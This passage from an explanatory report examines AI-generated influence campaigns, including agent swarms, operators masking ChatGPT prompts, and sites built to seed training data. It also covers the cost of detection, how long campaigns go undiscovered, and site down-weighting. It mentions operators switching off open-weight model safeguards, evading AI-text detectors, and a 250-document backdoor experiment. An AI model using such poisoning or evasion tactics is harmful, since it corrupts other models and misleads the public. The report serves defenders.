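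Most of these measures are based on how accounts behave, so a platform wouldn't have to decide which claims are true. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to adapt, for example by training swarms to imitate a genuine grassroots movement. The simulations would also need realistic honest accounts, which *TeleTwin*'s simulated Telegram lacked.

### Are such swarms in use?

An October 2026 paper with the same lead author is cautious. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a study of the risks for Africa, write that nobody has yet proven wide deployment of fully autonomous swarms. They describe four levels of automation:

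1. People use a model to write, translate or vary their posts.
2. People direct a set of invented personas, each with its own identity.
3. Agents change their messages and targets in response to what happens, with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

They expect mixed teams of people and models to be the more immediate danger, because people can supply local knowledge, trusted accounts and judgement.

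The best evidence of something beyond the second level is reporting by the New York Times. According to The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*, US officials and security researchers said hundreds of agents running on Chinese open-weight models had opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and posted about politics. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans and gained nearly 80,000 followers in total. ChinaTechNews' *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026) adds that the agents handled every stage, from creating accounts to coordinating messages, and that the campaigns were crude.

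These campaigns ran with little supervision, but the officials' description doesn't show that the agents learned from responses, which the third level requires. The officials also spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't check the evidence.

The reporting linked two more campaigns to Israeli companies. One of the companies, IntelEye, said it had been testing the safety of AI models. According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, an IntelEye co-founder said the company had bought 10,000 accounts, about 1,000 of them active, and had got only limited engagement. Automating the writing didn't remove the need for working accounts or an audience.

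There were earlier signs of similar systems. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that leaked documents suggested the Chinese company GoLaxy was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

Large numbers of fake posts don't always reach many people. Cyabra, a company that sells social media monitoring, examined about 274,000 posts on six US election campaigns in 2026 and judged roughly one in nine to be suspect. UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026) reports that real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X. A crawler would ignore views, so a campaign that barely reached voters could still supply a ninth of a model's text about those races. Cyabra also thought that people ran some of the fake profiles, so the count isn't a measure of AI swarms.

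### What a model's provider can see

Platforms and outside investigators usually see only what a campaign publishes, but a company that runs a chatbot may see the operators at work. Anthropic described nine influence cases in a September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. WDBO quotes the company as saying that "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built."

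OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (25 August 2026) describes one such investigation. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there, so the operators connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location. They wrote prompts in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian.

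Many of the comments promoted the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a group of experts based in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI found the comments on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, then examined the website they advertised. ChatGPT hadn't written the site's articles. Of the 36 that OpenAI sampled, the institute had copied 34 from elsewhere on the internet, sometimes crediting the wrong author. Another article called a German governing alliance "the Svetofor coalition", after a Slavic word for traffic light. The site also listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute.

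The campaign's audience was small. Typical posts got few views, and the institute's own accounts had few subscribers, though the related Telegram channels had 10,000–20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three on a six-category scale of impact, meaning that it had spread across several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences.

Someone had registered the website 18 months before the report, and the campaign had failed to find readers in that time, so this doesn't show that OpenAI stopped a dangerous campaign early. OpenAI considered the operation's infrastructure more significant than its reach, because the operators could have expanded it later. A chatbot could also cite the site's articles even if nobody had read the posts, though OpenAI doesn't claim that the operators intended this. OpenAI found the site only because the operators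 had used ChatGPT to advertise it.

Access to prompts also makes rewording much less effective as a disguise. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin network. Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign* reports that one prompt produced seven posts, which then appeared on six X accounts. A coordination detector would have had to infer that seven different texts were connected, but OpenAI had the prompt and could match its outputs exactly to the published posts.

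The posts' views ranged from 57 to more than 150,000. The accounts had from 827 to more than 600,000 followers, so account size probably mattered more than who wrote the post.

Operators sometimes also use chatbots for their paperwork. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from October 2026, covers a Russian operation behind a fake research centre in Latin America. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports that named the centre and described their work. They also asked it to find incidents they could claim credit for, even if they hadn't been involved. The reports helped expose the operation but were poor evidence of what it had achieved.

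### Operators who run their own models

None of this works if the operator runs an open-weight model on their own computers, because the developer then has no account to ban and no prompts to read. Discussing the agent campaigns in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says companies have less power to stop misuse of models that others can run independently. In most of those campaigns, the operators had also switched off the safeguards that would normally make a model refuse.

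An operator who rents computing power to run an open-weight model still leaves payment and account records with the rental company. But that company might not inspect what its customers generate.

The cases that AI companies report may therefore overrepresent careless operators. Darren Linvill, who studies propaganda at Clemson University, doubted that China would use OpenAI's models if it were serious about influencing the American debate on data centres (quoted in The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices*). However, some operators with real impact evidently do risk using them. The Latin American operation used ChatGPT, and it was the first that OpenAI had rated Category Five, the second-highest level.

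Banned operators can also come back or move to other providers. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that resumed using OpenAI's models after the company exposed it in October 2024, and that also made videos with other companies' tools. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI noted that more of the operators it banned seemed to be using several models. Each provider then sees only part of an operation unless the companies share what they find.

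### What does each document cost?

No published study gives the full cost per document for a campaign and for the people trying to find it. Some assumed prices can show where the expense lies. Suppose a model can write an article for half a cent, and a detector can read one for a tenth of a cent. Per document, the defender pays less. But the campaign pays only for its own pages, while the defender has to search everyone's:

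| Task | Documents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write a campaign's articles | 24,000 | $120 |
| Write them with evasion that costs 30 times as much | 24,000 | $3,600 |
| Scan one monthly web crawl | 2 billion | $2 million |
| Scan only the 1% that a cheap first filter selects | 20 million | $20,000, plus the first filter |

The multiple of 30 is the highest that Dhingra and Pruthi reported for avoiding a leading detector, and even then the text costs very little. The defender pays much more, but can search for every campaign in the crawl with a single scan, and developers could share the results. A leading developer could afford $2 million, but a small research group would need the cheap filter.

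The price of text is a poor guide to the cost of a campaign. One project that the Rybar network proposed had a budget of up to $600,000 a year, which would buy 120 million articles at half a cent each. The network's proposals also covered paid placements in French-language media, networks of local agents and large events, and cheaper models don't lower the cost of any of these. Schroeder and colleagues likewise caution in the Africa paper that cheap generation on ordinary computers doesn't establish what a complete campaign costs.

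A website meant only for crawlers can avoid much of that expense because it needs no audience, but it still needs web addresses, hosting and some way for crawlers to find it. Once text is nearly free, exposing and blocking sites will raise the operator's costs more than a higher price for generation would.

AI seems to help propagandists produce more. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, found that a Russia-linked site published more articles after adopting AI, with no loss of credibility in a survey experiment. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of propaganda, but considers its effect on public opinion an open question.

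### How long do campaigns go undiscovered?

The delay between a campaign's start and its exposure varies enormously:

| Campaign | Known start | Exposure or removal | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake video about a US Senate candidate | A Tuesday in October 2026 | X suspended the original account by late Wednesday | Under two days |
| Pravda network | June 2023 | VIGINUM's report, February 2024 | 8 months |
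| Invented journalists from Iran | July 2025 | OpenAI's report, October 2026 | 15 months |
| International Burke Institute | February 2025 | OpenAI's report, August 2026 | 18 months |

The Pravda row uses the date from which CheckFirst counts the network's articles and excludes the network's older portals. The exposure dates for the three slower cases are the dates of public reports, so investigators may have known earlier. OpenAI was looking at the Burke Institute's website by 17 July, more than five weeks before it published.

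Researchers already knew the operation behind the two-day case well. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that they recognised the methods of Storm-1516, a Russian group that stages fake videos and gets influencers to spread them. Even so, the video had about 857,000 views within 24 hours. View counts can be misleading, since researchers found bots inflating them for a different Russian operation, Matryoshka, but two days is still slow for a video meant to spread quickly.

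A campaign aimed at training data needs its pages to stay online until a crawler collects them, so removing them after two days might keep them out of the next monthly crawl altogether. The campaigns that took longer to discover are therefore the bigger problem, and those used new channels that nobody had thought to watch. The invented journalists, for example, published only about 100 articles in 15 months, in real news outlets, so there was no surge of pages to notice.

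The known delays are also biased toward campaigns that are easier to find. A campaign that started in 2023 and remains hidden has no end date, so it doesn't appear in the table.

### One hundred pages a day

Suppose a campaign publishes 100 pages a day and investigators find it after 240 days. By then it has published 24,000 pages, and any crawl made at that point could contain all of them. Blocking the site afterward wouldn't remove those pages from the crawl's archive.

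A crawl might contain far fewer. Common Crawl had only 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024, despite the network's enormous output. The 24,000 is therefore an upper limit on what a developer could collect from the campaign before filtering.

If the campaign publishes *r* pages a day for *T* days until someone removes it, it publishes *rT* pages in total. The effect on training depends roughly on this total. The effect on search also depends on how long each page stays online. The average page is online for *T*/2 days, so the campaign supplies about *rT*²/2 page-days (one page-day is one page online for one day).

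| Change | Pages a day | Days until discovery | Further days until removal | Pages published | Page-days online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 240 | 0 | 24,000 | 2.9 million |
| Generation costs a fifth as much | 500 | 240 | 0 | 120,000 | 14.4 million |
| Discovery is four times faster | 100 | 60 | 0 | 6,000 | 180,000 |
| Both | 500 | 60 | 0 | 30,000 | 900,000 |
| Removal takes another 120 days | 100 | 240 | 120 | 36,000 | 6.5 million |

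The second row assumes that the operator spends all the savings on more pages. If discovery is also four times faster, the campaign still gets slightly more pages into the archives than in the starting case, but those pages are available to search for less than a third as much time. Defenders could therefore be a little worse off when protecting training data but much better off when protecting search results.

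Removal matters as much as discovery. In the last row, the campaign publishes another 12,000 pages after investigators have found it. The Pravda network, for example, kept publishing after the EU sanctioned TigerWeb. On social media, new accounts often replace the ones that are removed. UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats* reports that X suspended 80% of the accounts Bloomberg had traced to Matryoshka's midterm campaign, and that new accounts appeared.

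A campaign that publishes faster also produces evidence faster, but the table treats publishing rate and delay as unrelated. In the earlier calculation on pooled texts, about 740 articles were enough for near-certain detection, even though each provided only weak evidence. A campaign publishing 100 articles a day reaches that number in just over a week. If it took 240 days to find, probably nobody had grouped its pages together and checked them.

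At one page a day, the same evidence would take two years to accumulate. Slow publishing also defeated the best coordination detector on Telegram. But after 240 days, this operator would have only 240 pages. That is plenty for a data void and close to the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in one experiment, but far fewer than the thousands researchers have typically used to teach a model a single false fact.

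### Searching old archives with new detectors

Blocking a site doesn't remove the copies of its pages that crawlers have already archived, which is a problem for defenders. But operators can't change those copies, so they can adapt only future articles to a new detector.

Suppose a model from 2024–25 wrote all 24,000 pages. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, general-purpose models of that period missed about 40% of such text when used as detectors, so they would miss roughly 9,600 pages. The 2026 models missed about 6%, so scanning all the pages again with them would leave fewer than 1,500 undetected.

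This only helps a developer recognise machine-written pages, and the developer would still have to work out which of them belonged to a campaign. A new clue about the operator can be more useful than a better detector. Once investigators identify one site's advertising code or host, they can search years of archives for other sites that used it, much as DFRLab did with TigerWeb.

Reused material can also suggest that a new campaign is linked to an older one. OpenAI found that an X account in one Chinese operation had posted images of the Philippine president shared earlier by accounts from an operation exposed in 2025. It did not consider this enough to prove a connection, since anyone can repost an image.

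A model trained before the scan has already learned from the pages, so rescanning helps only when the developer trains the next model. Rescanning would also be expensive at the assumed price of $2 million a crawl, so a developer with dozens of old crawls would probably start with the sites and subjects already under suspicion.

### Acting without proof

A developer can act with less certainty than a newspaper would want before naming a foreign agent. If a site has a 30% chance of belonging to a campaign, the developer can train on its pages less often without removing them all or accusing anyone.

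Suppose the developer cuts the site's weight to a tenth. If the site belongs to the campaign, its 24,000 pages would have roughly the effect of 2,400, and the operator would have to publish 240,000 to make up the difference. If the site is legitimate, the model still learns something from it, and readers can still visit it. Here the defender has an advantage, since a small change in settings forces the operator to do ten times as much work. But nobody seems to have tested the idea on a real campaign, and text is cheap enough that the operator could afford to publish ten times as much.

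Complete exclusion should need stronger evidence. Let *q* be the probability that a site is part of a campaign, *W* the harm from wrongly excluding an honest site, and *M* the harm from missing a planted one. Excluding the site does less expected harm than keeping it when

*q* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If a wrongful exclusion is nine times as harmful as a miss, the developer should exclude a site only if it is at least 90% sure. The threshold could be higher for an outlet that provides most of the independent news in a small language, and lower for a site with thousands of near-identical competitors.

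### The cost of being wrong

Those threshold calculations assume that someone can estimate the harm from mistakes, which is especially hard where detectors are weakest. In the Africa paper, Schroeder and colleagues note that limited data in many African languages may make AI-generated personas less convincing, but also makes detectors less accurate. A detector may miss coded local expressions and wrongly flag innocent ones. Attackers can work around the shortage by hiring local speakers or writing in English or French, but honest outlets that publish in the local language are still subject to the less accurate detectors.

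Innocent people can also be part of a real campaign. The fake research centre in Latin America employed local staff who interviewed experts and wrote original reports, apparently without knowing that Russians ran it. Blocking the centre's website would be reasonable, but calling everyone who wrote for it a propagandist would be unfair.

Correctly removing a state-backed campaign can still harm people who weren't involved, and the provider can't always prevent this. Facebook suspended government-linked accounts for coordinated manipulation during Uganda's 2021 election. The government blocked Facebook in response, which cut off ordinary users.

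Fear of a false accusation may also stop people from publishing, such as those who use a chatbot to translate their writing. An outlet can complain when a company removes it, but no count of false positives includes the articles that people were too afraid to publish. Schroeder and colleagues warn that proof-of-identity rules would deter bots but could endanger dissidents and whistleblowers who need to stay anonymous. They also expect manipulators to report their opponents as bots.

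Another objection to giving AI companies more responsibility for detection is that, according to a critic quoted by WDBO, they make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic decide what counts as an influence operation, and outsiders can't see most of the prompts behind those decisions. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordination and to provide a way to correct mistakes.
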